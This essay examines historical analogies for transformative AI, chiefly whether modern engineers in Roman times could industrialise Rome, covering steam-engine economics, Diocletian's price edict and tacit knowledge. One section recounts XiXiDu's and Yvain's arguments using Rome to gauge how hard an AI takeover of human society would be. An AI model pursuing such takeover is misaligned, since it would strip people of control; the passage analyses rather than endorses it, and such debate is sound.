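# Historical Analogies for Transformative Technology: Modern People in Ancient Rome, and What the Comparison Can Say About AI

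## The thought experiment and its versions

Historical analogies for transformative technology are arguments about a coming technology based on what an earlier one did. A transformative technology changes an economy and a society about as much as agriculture or industry did. People who try to foresee the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use such analogies, usually to the Industrial Revolution. In a rarer comparison, the Roman case, people consider what would happen if modern people or modern industrial knowledge arrived in the Roman Empire. Novelists have sent modern people into the distant past since the nineteenth century, and the Roman case has appeared in arguments about AI since at least 2012.

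Suppose that twenty engineers from the present arrive in the city of Rome in 100 AD, early in the reign of the emperor Trajan. What exists in 150 AD that would not have existed without them? One person may imagine steam pumps in the Spanish mines and printers in every large town, while another may imagine that the engineers die and leave nothing behind. Both can defend their answer because the question leaves so much open. The answer depends on whether twenty people come or twenty thousand, whether they carry tools and handbooks or only what they remember, who pays for them and protects them, and whether fifty years is long enough for this kind of work.

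### Rome around 100 AD and Britain after 1700

In 100 AD, the Roman Empire held the whole Mediterranean coast and much of Europe up to the Rhine and the Danube. Estimates of its population vary widely, but a common figure is around 60 million, of whom perhaps four in five farmed. Human and animal muscle supplied most of the power, with some help from wood fires, sails and water mills. Slaves did a large part of the labour in mines, in households and on big estates. The Romans had concrete, cranes, long aqueducts and good iron tools.

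*Romae Industriae*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists inventions the Romans also lacked, including the spinning wheel, the windmill, cast iron, movable type, the mechanical clock, the compass and Arabic numerals. It adds that the crank with a connecting rod appeared only in the third century or later. People did know something about steam power. Hero of Alexandria, probably in the first century AD, described a hollow sphere that spun as steam escaped from it, but no surviving record shows anyone using the device to do work.

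Britain in 1700 was also still largely a farming country, though it already had printed books, cast iron and a large coal trade. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in 1709, and Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a mine in 1712. Machines for spinning cotton came in the 1760s. James Watt patented a much more efficient steam engine in 1769, and the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830. By 1850 British miners dug roughly twenty times as much coal as in 1700, the population had about tripled, and only a little over a fifth of workers still farmed. Economic historians estimate that output per person only roughly doubled over the same 150 years.

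These dates bear on the twenty engineers. Fifty years from Newcomen's engine leads only to 1762, before Watt's patent and almost seventy years before the Liverpool line, and Newcomen worked in a country that had much of what Rome lacked. If the engineers merely match the British pace, the Rome of 150 AD has some pumps and little else. To do more they would have to go faster than Britain did. Perhaps they could, since they know where the work leads. (Why Rome did not industrialise on its own is a separate and much older dispute.)

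### Sending people back

Mark Twain's novel *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889) sends one man back to sixth-century England rather than Rome. Hank Morgan, a superintendent in a Connecticut arms factory, escapes burning at the stake by "predicting" a solar eclipse whose date he remembers, and King Arthur makes him chief minister. He builds schools, workshops and telegraph lines, partly in secret. The Church eventually turns the country against him, and he blows up his own factories in the war that follows.

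L. Sprague de Camp set *Lest Darkness Fall* (1939) in Rome itself, but in 535 AD, when Gothic kings ruled Italy. His hero, the archaeologist Martin Padway, teaches Arabic numerals to a Syrian banker, gets a loan and distils brandy. The profits lead to a printing press, a newspaper and a line of semaphore towers, and Padway's knowledge of the coming wars wins him influence at court. De Camp allows his hero less technical success than Twain does. Padway tries and fails to make gunpowder and a mechanical clock, although he understands in principle how they work. Neither plot is evidence about history, but both novels show that a traveller needs much more than knowledge, such as the king's fear that Morgan relies on or the credit that Padway gets from the banker.

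The best-known version without a plot is *How would you take over Rome?* (Yvain, 2012), a contest for readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The player arrives in 1 AD, anywhere in the world, with no objects from the future and no Roman citizenship, but with enough money to live as a patrician for a year. The player knows everything humanity knew in 2012, speaks every language of the day, has Cicero's oratory and Caesar's tactical skill, and never loses the will to work. To win, the player must become emperor, or control a state that conquers the city of Rome, before dying.

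Many of the plans readers posted used hardly any technology. One player would go to Rhodes, where the future emperor Tiberius was living in retirement, impress him with prophecies about the deaths of the other heirs, and persuade him to name the player his successor. Another would go to China first and win the Han court's trust by predicting a change in the course of the Yellow River. A player who relied more on technology would buy an estate in Spain, raise its harvests with horse collars, better ploughs and fertiliser, treat the workers with penicillin, and spend the profits on wagons and weapons. Critics asked how a single year's money could buy an estate. They added that any educated Roman could copy a pulley, and that a provincial governor would soon hear of a stranger with a secret workshop full of smiths.

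The horse collar was also a doubtful asset. Another contributor to Yvain's thread found that experiments with reconstructed ancient harness since 1977 suggest that Roman horses could pull nearly as much as horses in modern collars, and that the collar's main benefit was in ploughing. A traveller who relies on popular history may therefore set out to solve a problem that was smaller than they believe.

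The exercise also measures a different result from the fifty-year question. A player can win the throne by prophecy without changing the economy, and an engineer who never gains any power can still spread a better pump across the empire. People who disagree about what would happen in Rome sometimes do so only because they have different results in mind.

*Cultural accumulation* (2020), an essay from the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, considers how much modern people sent to 1200 AD could rebuild, depending on how many go and what they know between them. It argues that one ordinary person could rebuild very little, because most people cannot even say what a bicycle looks like. Someone who builds bicycles at home could probably demonstrate the idea in wood, leather and cast iron with help from local craftsmen, though perhaps nobody would pay to ride the result. Even the entire society of 2020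 might not get back to its own level quickly, because its members know how to make modern goods with modern tools and may no longer know how to make them with medieval ones.

One reader of the essay objected that a few minutes with a pencil is a poor test, and that a day or two of thought would be enough to work out a bicycle. Another reader disagreed, and they bet 500 dollars at even odds. The first reader recorded videos of the attempt, but the two could not settle from the recordings whether the drawings were good enough. They called the bet off, which left unresolved one of the few parts of the question that anyone could test in a weekend.

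Contributors to both discussions thought political support mattered at least as much as any invention. But rulers could also be dangerous. One of Yvain's readers cited a story, told by both Pliny the Elder and Petronius, about a craftsman who invented a glass that dented instead of breaking. In Petronius's version, the emperor kills him so that gold will keep its value. Pliny mentions only the destruction of the workshop and doubted the story, but Romans evidently found it believable that an emperor might treat a useful invention as a threat.

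Time is harder to pin down, because how much the traveller needs depends on the period. A commenter on *Cultural accumulation* guessed that a well-prepared traveller who landed in 1700 might take over the world in about twenty years, since the ships and armies to reach all of it already existed, while one who landed in the Stone Age might need two hundred. Another commenter thought nearly the opposite, because a traveller who arrives later has a smaller lead over the locals, and someone like Louis XIV would hear of the new inventions and have them copied. Both are guesses, and they conflict partly because the first commenter was thinking about how much of the world the traveller could reach and the second about rivals. Versions of the thought experiment can also vary the rivals. One participant in the Rome exercise proposed sending back everyone who had already posted a plan, all at once,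 to see who reached the throne first.

### Romans who look forward, and a Roman who visits

Sending modern people back to Rome tests whether they could put their knowledge to use. In another version, there are no visitors, and the question is whether a Roman in 100 AD could have predicted what was coming. Someone who had watched Hero's sphere spin might have guessed that steam could one day turn a wheel, but to predict the railway, they would also have had to foresee cheap iron, coal and paying passengers. The answer depends on what the forecaster already knows and how far ahead he has to look, rather than on the number of travellers or the emperor's favour.

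In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, XiXiDu (2012) imagines a Babylonian mathematician whose mind runs on a supercomputer, and asks whether he would discover modern science just by thinking faster. XiXiDu regards that as pure speculation, because many insights may depend on experiments, which extra thinking cannot speed up by much.

Whether a Roman who predicted "more of the same" would have been right depends on what counts as change, and people disagree about that even with hindsight. *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future*, a 2013 LessWrong discussion about the coming century, opens with the claim that the basic conditions of life have stayed more or less the same since the Roman Empire. A commenter replied that world population had grown roughly twentyfold, output per person also about twentyfold (a hundredfold in rich countries), and life expectancy about threefold. The commenter gave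 no sources, and any figure for Roman incomes rests on thin evidence, but the gap would still be enormous if every number were halved. The original poster was not persuaded, because the claim was about human experience and the commenter had measured goods and years of life.

In the remaining version a Roman comes to the present and somebody has to explain it. Adam Jermyn, in *A Roman in a Modern Court*, tried this on Quantum Frontiers, a physics blog, with a visitor from the first millennium BC and with language assumed to be no obstacle. His explanation rests on five discoveries:

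- Every living thing contains a tiny blueprint, and people have learned to rewrite it, which made food cheap.
- Hot air and steam expand and can push solid objects, which gave fast vehicles and cheap manufactured goods.
- An invisible fluid lives in metals and carries power between cities almost at once.
- Light can push this fluid from a distance, so that messages need no wire.
- Machines can make decisions.

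Jermyn spends the longest on the last item. He asks the Roman to picture a forked water channel with a blade that directs the flow, and a lever that lets water in a second channel move the blade. Enough of these switches together can keep accounts or predict the weather. Modern people build them very small and use the invisible fluid instead of water.

This is a good explanation of a computer, and a Roman who had seen an aqueduct could follow it, but he could not then build a computer. His understanding also doesn't show that he could have predicted computers, because Jermyn knew which five ideas to pick, while the Roman would have had to find them among countless others. One reader of the essay doubted Jermyn's choice of ideas, replying that the expansion of hot gas was not enough for an industrial revolution, which was fundamentally a cultural change.

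Explanation may also have a limit. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity" brought about by minds smarter than ours, compared people with a goldfish in a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). The goldfish could not understand the interview, however it was worded. Vinge also recalled an objection from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who said that he intended to ride the curve of progress himself and would find it quite clear on the way. Jermyn's Roman differs from the goldfish because he has a mind like ours, and from Moravec because he has missed the intervening centuries.

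### The Roman case as an argument about AI

Any of these stories becomes an argument from analogy when someone uses it to draw a conclusion about something else. The arguer claims to understand one case, the source, and wants to learn about another, the target. They assume that some relation in the source also holds in the target, and they base their conclusion on it. If the relation does not hold in the target, the analogy does not support the conclusion, however vivid the source is.

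XiXiDu used Rome in this way against the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI. XiXiDu argued that the institute's case needed many separate premises to be true together, including that fast computation alone could be enough to overpower humanity. To cast doubt on that premise, XiXiDu imagined a hundred leading scientists and military strategists in ancient Rome. Yvain set the takeover exercise in response to a recent post that had compared AI with a modern person in Rome, and drew nearly the opposite lesson.

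| Part of the argument | XiXiDu | Yvain |
|---|---|---|
| Source case | A hundred experts with machine guns in the Roman Empire | One person of near-perfect intellect, without modern objects, in 1 AD |
| Target case | An AI on a supercomputer in today's society | An AI in today's society |
| Relation carried over | Knowledge gives little power without the industry that makes the tools | One very capable mind must gain control of a large society |
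| Conclusion | Fast computation alone may well not be enough | Taking Rome is at least as hard as what the AI would have to do |

XiXiDu compared the experts' knowledge to whatever an AI could work out by thinking, and the machine guns to the supercomputer. The Romans adapt, the ammunition runs out, and the experts cannot make more because that would take a whole technological civilisation. So the argument depends on whether an AI would be cut off from industry as the experts are.

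Yvain's conclusion sets an upper bound on the difficulty of the AI's task, but only if every difference that matters makes that task easier than the traveller's. Yvain named two that do, a true advantage in intelligence and the greater number of dangerous technologies within reach. But a commenter pointed to a difference that makes the AI's task harder. The traveller in Rome knows the future, down to the year in which each heir will die, and an AI in the present would not. Several of the cleverest plans depended on that knowledge. The bound can also be correct but uninformative. If nearly every traveller would fail in Rome, the AI's task might still be easy or impossible, and we could not tell which from the thought experiment.

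Both arguments concern conquest. Neither XiXiDu nor Yvain asked how fast an economy would grow after the visitors arrived, which is closer to what most AI forecasts try to estimate. More recent writers on AI have used other periods of history, and for more modest purposes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, uses a historical thought experiment to illustrate how much disruption could come from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Such an illustration can help readers picture very fast change, but showing that change would be that fast requires separate evidence. For the twenty engineers in Rome, that evidence has to come from what inventions require before anyone can make and use them.

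## The case that knowledge alone would have changed little

The case for expecting little of the twenty engineers can start with Hero's sphere, which showed educated people in Roman Egypt that steam could turn something. Nobody built on it. The principle was only a small part of a useful steam engine. The rest was complements, the things a technology needs before it is useful, such as fuel, materials, tools, skills, buyers and laws. The engineers would bring their ideas to Rome without most of these complements.

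### Why Hero's device led nowhere

J. G. Landels, who describes Hero's device in *Engineering in the Ancient World*, built a working model and had most trouble with the joint where the steam pipe from the cauldron enters the hollow ball. The joint leaked steam when it was loose and lost energy to friction when it was tight. The model still reached about 1,500 turns a minute, and Landels suggests that Hero's ball may have been the fastest-spinning object of its time, except possibly a spinning top.

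Hero's steam engine had speed but very little force, so a user would have had to gear it down and lose more energy. Landels thought its overall efficiency might have been as low as 1 per cent. At that efficiency, a version big enough to do one man's work (about a tenth of a horsepower) would need to burn roughly two pounds of charcoal an hour. Landels reckoned that the labour of fetching fuel, stoking the fire and looking after the machine would cost far more than the man it replaced.

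Hero's other devices contained most of the parts of a better engine. He knew about pumps with metal cylinders and pistons, and he used a valve that held water under pressure and a round pressure vessel, the strongest shape for thin metal. As far as anyone knows, he never tried running a pump in reverse, with steam pushing the piston. Landels considered several technical reasons for this, including poor fuel, but concluded that the real causes were probably economic and social.

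### From firewood to railways

The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?*, gives a detailed version of the economic explanation. He argues that an invention has an effect only when a workable design and a profitable use exist at the same time. Early versions of a machine usually work badly, so the first use must be one where the faults hardly matter. Britain happened to have a series of uses for steam engines, each of which kept people building them until they were good enough for the next.

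The series starts with a shortage of firewood. Farmers had cleared most of Britain's forests in antiquity, and by 1000 only about 15 per cent of England was wooded, a share that later fell to around 5 per cent. From the sixteenth century, people who could no longer get cheap wood turned to coal for cooking and heating. At first they dug it from seams at the surface. Once those ran out, miners had to go deeper, and most mines that reach below the water table fill with water. Men or animals could work the pumps, but deeper mines needed more power to lift the water out.

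Newcomen's engine of 1712 did this work with a piston that hung from one end of a rocking beam, inside a cylinder above a boiler. A weight at the other end of the beam helped pull the piston up while low-pressure steam filled the space below it. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston down, which pulled on the beam and worked the pump. According to Technics History's *The Triumvirate* (2021), the engine burned vast quantities of coal because it had to reheat the cylinder for every stroke after the spray had cooled it.

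The owner of a coal mine could accept this waste because the fuel lay at the top of the shaft and cost very little. The owner of an iron or gold mine would have had to haul fuel in by wagon or boat, and Devereaux thinks such an owner would have done better to hire more men.

Over the following decades, engineers at the coal mines made the engine stronger and less wasteful. Watt's version, which Devereaux dates to 1776, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. Watt later added gearing that turned the jerky up-and-down movement into smooth rotation. People could now use engines away from coal mines, but only where they needed a great deal of rotation.

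One miller with a decent watermill could grind the grain of many farmers, so a faster mill would not have produced much more flour. In cloth-making, however, spinning was the bottleneck. It took 80 per cent or more of the labour of turning fibre into cloth, and weavers with the new flying shuttle were using up thread faster than before. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of 1765 let one person spin several threads at once by turning a crank. The jenny was still limited by the strength of the spinner's arm, but the shortage of thread made it worth buying.

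It also brought spinners out of their cottages and into workshops, where one large source of power could drive many machines. Mill owners tried water first, but Britain had a limited number of good sites for waterwheels, and wind was too irregular, so they turned to steam. (Devereaux simplifies a little here. The jenny remained mostly a hand machine, and the mills used water and steam to drive its relatives, the water frame and the spinning mule.) Profits from cotton paid for better engines, which took on more kinds of work. The first steam locomotives, from 1804, hauled coal at collieries, again beside cheap fuel, for about two decades before they were efficient enough for public railways.

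Several of these conditions held almost nowhere outside Britain. Britain had coal, a large wool trade and, through its conquests in India, a growing supply of cotton. Devereaux wonders what would have happened if Spain or Portugal had controlled India instead, though he regards the question as unanswerable. The cotton might then have gone to countries where coal was neither cheap nor common, and the steam engine might never have been used beyond the coal mines.

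### Newcomen's plans in Roman hands

Rome had none of this. The Romans burned some coal, but much less than wood and charcoal, and Landels found no evidence that they mined it at depth. They spun thread on hand-held drop spindles. By Devereaux's estimate, their standard loom was about a tenth as productive as one with a flying shuttle, so even a spinning wheel would have produced more thread than Roman weavers could use. Roman engineers did drain deep mines, but mostly for precious metals, in places where there was no coal nearby to fuel an engine.

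Suppose one of the twenty engineers had a complete set of Newcomen's drawings. Devereaux argues that the Romans could not have built the engine without first developing new technologies, and that they would have had no profitable use for it afterwards. His main reason for the first claim is that the engine needs a strong metal cylinder. A cannon is such a cylinder, closed at one end, and European rulers had competed for three centuries to make the best cannon. Newcomen could draw on that experience, which the Romans had never had a reason to acquire. They could perhaps have cast everything in bronze, but Devereaux notes that this would have had its own problems.

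The link between guns and engines was direct. The introduction to Triewald's *Short Description of the Fire- and Air-Machine at the Dannemora Mines*, a 1734 account by a Swede who had worked on early engines in England, mentions a brass cylinder cast by a gunfounder. But the Romans already had pistons and cylinders in Hero's pumps, and Newcomen's engine needed much less precision than Watt's. Its steam was barely above atmospheric pressure, and a leather seal with a layer of water on top could close the gaps around an uneven piston. Watt's engine needed a far more accurate cylinder, which he got only after the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine for boring cannon. So the argument from cannon is stronger for Watt's engine than for Newcomen's. The Romans' difficulty with Newcomen's engine would have been its size, since the cylinder of the 1712 engine was 21 inches across and nearly eight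 feet tall, many times larger than a hand pump's.

Devereaux's second claim, that there was no profitable use, depends partly on how much powered machinery the Romans already wanted. He describes them as only slowly beginning to replace muscle with water power in their mills. Andrew Wilson (2002) argues that they used water power widely and for varied purposes by the first century AD, and that machines had an important effect on the Roman economy. If Wilson is right, Roman owners were willing to pay for machines that saved labour, and the engineers would have had customers, at least in mining.

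### Crawford's explanation

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, found Devereaux's account well informed but unsatisfying. In *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, published on The Roots of Progress, he accepts that Rome lacked the preconditions for industry but doesn't believe they were as narrow as British coal and Indian cotton. Eighteenth-century inventors were making progress on many unrelated problems at once, which looks to him like a general ability to solve problems rather than a lucky break. He suggests that there may be many paths to industry and that the Romans were near the beginning of all of them.

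Crawford compares asking why the Romans did not industrialize with asking why they did not invent the computer. They lacked many things a computer requires, including electricity and most of the mathematics, and he thinks the same is true of industry, though less obviously. Besides missing inventions, he points to low farm productivity, the absence of an experimental method, and news that travelled in handwriting. The Romans had not even reached the limit of what people can do with simple wooden tools, and they had little reason to automate workshops while most of the population still had to grow food. He also doubts that a society can go from the drop spindle to the spinning mule without the spinning wheel in between, or that doing so would be profitable.

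The two disagree most clearly about a Britain without coal. Crawford finds it implausible that the world would still be without industry three hundred years later, let alone a thousand. Devereaux can't see a plausible route to industry that doesn't start with coal and soon involve cloth, although he admits he can't rule one out. Crawford also takes the graph of world output rising over the centuries as evidence of an underlying process that would have got around a missing coalfield, while Devereaux thinks such graphs hide how much depended on particular accidents.

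The graph can't settle this, because it shows only one history. Farming is a more useful comparison, since people in different parts of the world invented it separately. One of Devereaux's readers pointed out that a historian who knew only Mesopotamia might conclude that farming required wheat, and other readers brought up the maize and potatoes of the Americas. Industry spread too fast for anyone to invent it a second time. The farming case therefore supports Crawford, but only as a warning against assuming that the British conditions were necessary.

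Crawford suggests that Rome might have industrialised within centuries had it not collapsed. But as some of his readers pointed out, the eastern half of the empire long outlived the western half, and scientific work continued there and in the Arab world without leading to an industrial revolution. Another reader called the argument an appeal to incredulity. In a reply on The Roots of Progress, Crawford held that Rome would have needed centuries to industrialise even with ideal institutions.

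What the twenty engineers should do depends on which explanation is right. If Devereaux is right, they should look for a place where a bad engine would already be profitable, and they may search the whole empire without finding one. If Crawford is right, no single machine matters very much, and they should work through the missing inventions in order, starting with better farming and the spinning wheel. Crawford's estimate of centuries is for Romans who had to discover everything themselves. The engineers would already know some of what he lists, such as the experimental method and better arithmetic, but they could not bring surplus wealth, large markets or a supply of cast iron with them.

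### The fuel bill of a Roman engine

We can partly calculate whether a Newcomen engine would have paid for itself in a Roman mine, because the necessary prices survive. In 301 AD, the emperor Diocletian and his co-rulers tried to stop inflation by setting maximum prices for more than 1,200 goods and services. *An English translation of the Edict on Maximum Prices* (Kropff, 2016) lists 25 denarii a day, plus his keep, for a farm labourer and 150 denarii for a wagonload of firewood weighing 1,200 Roman pounds, or about 393 kilograms. These prices date from two centuries after the engineers' arrival, and sellers may often have ignored them. But the calculation needs only the ratio of wages to wood prices, and both come from the same list.

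The obvious model for the engine is the one Newcomen built near Dudley Castle in 1712. It made twelve strokes a minute and lifted ten gallons of water from a depth of 153 feet at each stroke, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*. Ten gallons of water weigh 100 pounds. A foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot, so the engine did 100 × 153 × 12 = 183,600 foot-pounds of work a minute, or about 5.6 horsepower. In 24 hours it would do 264 million foot-pounds.

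Engineers of the time measured efficiency by an engine's "duty", the work it did for each bushel of coal. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* reports that John Smeaton, the leading English engineer of his day, calculated the duty of fifteen engines at Newcastle in 1769 and found an average of 5.59 million foot-pounds. An engine with that duty would have needed 47 bushels a day to do the work of the one at Dudley Castle. At about 84 pounds to the bushel, this is 1.8 tonnes of coal, which releases around 50 gigajoules of heat when burned. Only 0.7 per cent of that energy went into lifting water.

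A Roman mine would burn wood. Air-dried firewood gives about 15 megajoules per kilogram, a little over half as much as good coal, so the same heat would take about 3.35 tonnes a day, or 8.5 wagonloads.

The engine would compete with gangs of men on treadwheels. Landels puts the power of a man treading a pump at a tenth of a horsepower, so matching the engine would take 56 men working at any moment, even if their pumps wasted nothing. With eight-hour shifts, the mine would pay 167 men a day. Landels guesses that a Roman screw pump was 40 to 50 per cent efficient, and at 50 per cent the mine would need twice as many men.

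| | Engine burning firewood | Men with perfect pumps | Men with pumps that waste half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed per day | 8.5 wagonloads | 167 men | 334 men |
| Price of each | 150 denarii | 25 denarii | 25 denarii |
| Daily cost | about 1,280 denarii | about 4,175 denarii | about 8,350 denarii |

Using men would therefore cost more than three times as much as using the engine, even with pumps better than any the Romans had, and more than six times as much with realistic pumps. A less efficient engine would still be cheaper. *Long Benton Colliery*, a page in Grace's Guide, an archive of British industrial history, records a duty of only 4.6 million foot-pounds for an old engine that Smeaton replaced in 1774. At that rate, the firewood would cost about 1,560 denarii a day. Robert Allen's *How prosperous were the Romans?*, which uses the same edict, finds that Roman labourers earned just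 enough for a minimal subsistence, so the engine's advantage is not due only to expensive labour.

On these figures, the labour needed to tend Hero's sphere explains its failure better than wasted fuel does. Each sphere doing one man's work would have needed someone to tend it, while a few stokers could tend a Newcomen engine that did the work of more than fifty men at once. Newcomen's engine, at 0.7 per cent, was if anything less efficient than Landels's guess for the sphere.

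The calculation leaves out transport, and including it brings the result closer to what Devereaux expects. The edict allowed a carrier to charge 20 denarii a mile for a wagonload of 1,200 pounds, so each extra mile between the woods and the mine adds about 170 denarii a day. The engine loses its advantage over perfect pumps when the wood has to travel 17 Roman miles (25 kilometres), and over realistic ones at about 41. Devereaux predicts that an engine running on local timber would soon have used up the nearby trees. It would burn around 1,200 tonnes a year, which a few square kilometres of well-managed woodland could replace. But a mine also needed timber to hold up its tunnels and charcoal to smelt its ore, so a careless owner could easily have used up the woodland, as he predicts.

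Slaves did much of the work in Roman mines, and an owner paid for their food rather than a wage. The engine's firewood costs as much as 167 men at a little under 8 denarii each a day. Diocletian capped wheat at 100 denarii for a measure of about 17.5 litres, so a kilogram, roughly a man's bread for a day, came to 7 or 8 denarii. Feeding slaves to work perfect pumps would therefore cost about as much as the firewood. With realistic pumps the engine is still cheaper, and the owner also had to buy, clothe and guard the slaves. Animals would have been cheaper than either where there was room for them to turn a wheel.

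The remaining omissions are building and repairing the engine. Bronze cost 50 denarii a pound, and a smith could charge 8 more for working it. A bronze cylinder the size of the Dudley Castle engine's, with walls an inch thick, would weigh over 900 kilograms and cost about 166,000 denarii. The engine would save that much in wages in about eight weeks, even compared with perfect pumps. A rich silver mine could afford that. But the price leaves out failed castings, and a founder might not have been able to cast the cylinder at all. The mine would also have to pay for a boiler, a beam and a pump. When a part broke, the nearest person who understood it might be one of the twenty engineers, several hundred miles away.

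The early use of steam engines at metal mines is also evidence against the strict version of Devereaux's claim, in which the engine made sense only at coal mines. Pole reports that the first steam engine in Cornwall probably stood at a tin mine, Wheal Vor, a little before 1714. All the coal in the district came by sea from South Wales, and the tax on it alone cost nearly £350 a year for each engine, which made many mine owners hesitate for years. Yet when Smeaton visited Cornwall in 1770, before Watt's engine was on sale, he noted eighteen large engines there. An engine by the English builder Isaac Potter was also draining a mine at Nová Baňa, in what is now Slovakia, as early as 1722. Metal mines could evidently afford a wasteful engine when their ore was rich enough. But the Cornish owners bought their coal from an existing industry and their engines from people who built them for a living.

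The prices and the Cornish engines count against Devereaux's claim that the Romans would have had no profitable use for the machine. His claim about building it is stronger, because the Romans would have had to make a Newcomen engine before it could save a silver mine any money, even if it might have done so every day it ran.

### How much one person knows

The traveller would be working largely from memory. Katja Grace's *Cultural accumulation* explains how a society can lose the knowledge it would need to start again. Each generation inherits tools and instructions for using them to make slightly better ones. Once the new tools work, people stop teaching the old methods. On Grace's account, much of what looks like human knowledge is stored in objects, which the traveller leaves at home. An engineer who designs microwave ovens could not build one in 1200, because he would lack the equipment,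 and the tools needed to make that equipment.

One of her readers gave steel as an example. The Bessemer converter, a nineteenth-century furnace, made steel cheap, but building one takes several tons of steel, which a medieval smith could produce only by hand and at enormous cost. The same problem applies to the machines that shape the converter's parts. This reader guessed that a medieval society with modern education, open trade and no wars would still need three to ten generations to catch up, but called the guess very uninformed. Another reader thought mathematics was the great exception, since it needs little equipment and exists almost entirely in people's heads.

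Psychologists had tested whether people know what a bicycle looks like, so Grace could treat it as well known that most don't. Rebecca Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, asked people to complete a sketch of a bicycle and to pick out the correct frame, pedals and chain from several drawings. Many made mistakes that would have left the bicycle unusable, and some ran the chain around both wheels, which would stop the rider from steering. Frequent cyclists made fewer errors, as did people who had a real bicycle in front of them during the test, but both groups still made some.

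People also tend not to notice such gaps until they try to fill them. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain in writing how they worked. People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations. A traveller might therefore set off for Rome wrongly confident that he understood such devices well enough to build them.

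For *The Toaster Project*, which he began in 2008, the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a cheap electric toaster from raw materials he collected himself. He bought one for about £4, took it apart and counted some 400 pieces. He limited himself to five materials: steel, mica, copper, nickel and plastic. Modern metallurgy textbooks, written for people with a steel industry, were little help with iron, and he learned more from a sixteenth-century manual. The metal from his first furnace broke when he hammered it, and he finally smelted a small piece of iron in a microwave oven. He melted down coins for nickel, and he gave up on making plastic from oil and melted waste plastic instead. After nine months and almost £1,200, he plugged the toaster into the mains, and the heating element burned out within seconds.

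Thwaites had a finished toaster to copy, so he did not need to remember the design. He struggled partly because he lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. A smelter judges a furnace by the colour of the flame and the feel of the metal, and Thwaites could learn only some of this from the sixteenth-century manual. He also lacked trading partners, whereas the makers of the £4 toaster bought their nickel from a company that deals in nothing else.

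The reader behind the abandoned bicycle bet also objected to the drawing tests. In the day or two he asked for, he would experiment, put together the scattered facts he knew about bicycles, and notice when a part could not work. Someone who has drawn the chain around both wheels will see the mistake as soon as he imagines turning a corner. The reader who bet against him still thought he would probably fail, but agreed that any error a builder would obviously discover during assembly should not count against him. Another participant wondered how many other findings about what people can't do would hold up if the subjects were paid to concentrate on the task for a week.

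This is a fair criticism of the drawing tests as evidence about time travellers. The tests measure what people can recall on demand, whereas the engineers would have years. They would also know that the machine is possible and roughly what it looks like, which would spare them most of the original inventors' wrong turns. The two who bet agreed that they would learn more from seeing whether one of them could build a decent bicycle in a month from the raw materials in a hardware store, but neither wanted to spend a month on it. Another reader pointed out that a usable bicycle depends on ball bearings, which most riders have never seen.

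Days of trial and error can correct a design but help much less with materials, as Thwaites found over nine months. He was a designer rather than a metallurgist and worked almost alone, while a traveller with money could hire the best smiths in Rome. Those smiths could have made Thwaites's iron in a few days, but nobody in the empire could have sold him the nickel he needed.

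## The case that a few ideas would have changed much

A Roman carpenter could have made a spinning wheel from wood, cord and a little iron if someone had described it to him. People who expect a lot from the twenty engineers usually have inventions like this in mind. They think Rome had the materials, craftsmen and customers for several important machines and lacked only the ideas.

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Romae Industriae* that the Romans did not industrialise by themselves because they were short of ideas. That explanation is the most hopeful one for a traveller who brings ideas and little else.

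### Roman demand for heat and power

Tabarrok first disputes Devereaux's claim that Rome had none of Britain's advantages. The empire held Britain, with all its coal, for more than three hundred years. Roman potteries needed a great deal of heat, and some could fire 40,000 pots at once. Monte Testaccio, a hill in the city of Rome, is made of the remains of at least 53 million discarded olive-oil jars.

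The Romans also had many uses for a turning wheel. At Barbegal in southern France, a stack of water wheels ground grain for tens of thousands of people. Elsewhere, rotary power drove saws, pumps, bellows and hammers for crushing ore. A series of large wheels lifted water out of the Rio Tinto mines in Spain. Tabarrok mentions these wheels alongside water-powered machinery, but men probably trod them. This helps his case, because an engine could have replaced those men.

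He doesn't think slavery made such machines pointless. Labour was the largest cost of almost everything the Romans produced, whether the workers were slaves or free, so owners had a reason to save labour. Planters in the American South, for example, bought cotton gins even though they owned slaves.

The evidence about fuel is weaker than it looks. Monte Testaccio grew over roughly 250 years, so its 53 million jars average about 210,000 a year. An empty jar weighed around 30 kilograms. If each kilogram of pottery took one or two kilograms of wood to fire, making the jars used between 6,000 and 13,000 tonnes of wood a year, about as much fuel as five to ten Newcomen engines burned. Most of the jars also came from southern Spain, far from the British coalfields.

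Having coal does not create a market for it either. The economic historian Robert Allen writes in VoxEU that in fifteenth-century London, wood and coal cost the same for a given amount of heat, and few people wanted coal because it was dirty. London then grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to 200,000 in 1600, and wood became twice as expensive as coal. Roman London was never much larger than the London of 1500. A mill with a good water supply, like Barbegal, also doesn't need an engine. Tabarrok's examples therefore show that Romans would have paid for better mills and pumps, but they don't show much demand for steam.

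He accepts that Crawford's list of missing inventions matters, but points out that all the surviving Roman texts would fit on an old thumb drive, so the Romans may have had more inventions than we know of. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon, shows how much a single find can change what we know about ancient technology. Mokyr, in *Classical Antiquity*, also thinks historians probably underrate ancient technology because so little evidence survives. In his view, the greatest technical successes of the Greeks and Romans were in handling information, through coinage, the alphabet, shorthand and geometry.

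Tabarrok adds that the list doesn't explain why nobody thought of the spinning wheel if the Romans could have made one. He blames a culture in which slaves did most manual work and free people therefore looked down on it. Successful merchants bought country estates instead of improving their workshops, and Cicero praised them for it.

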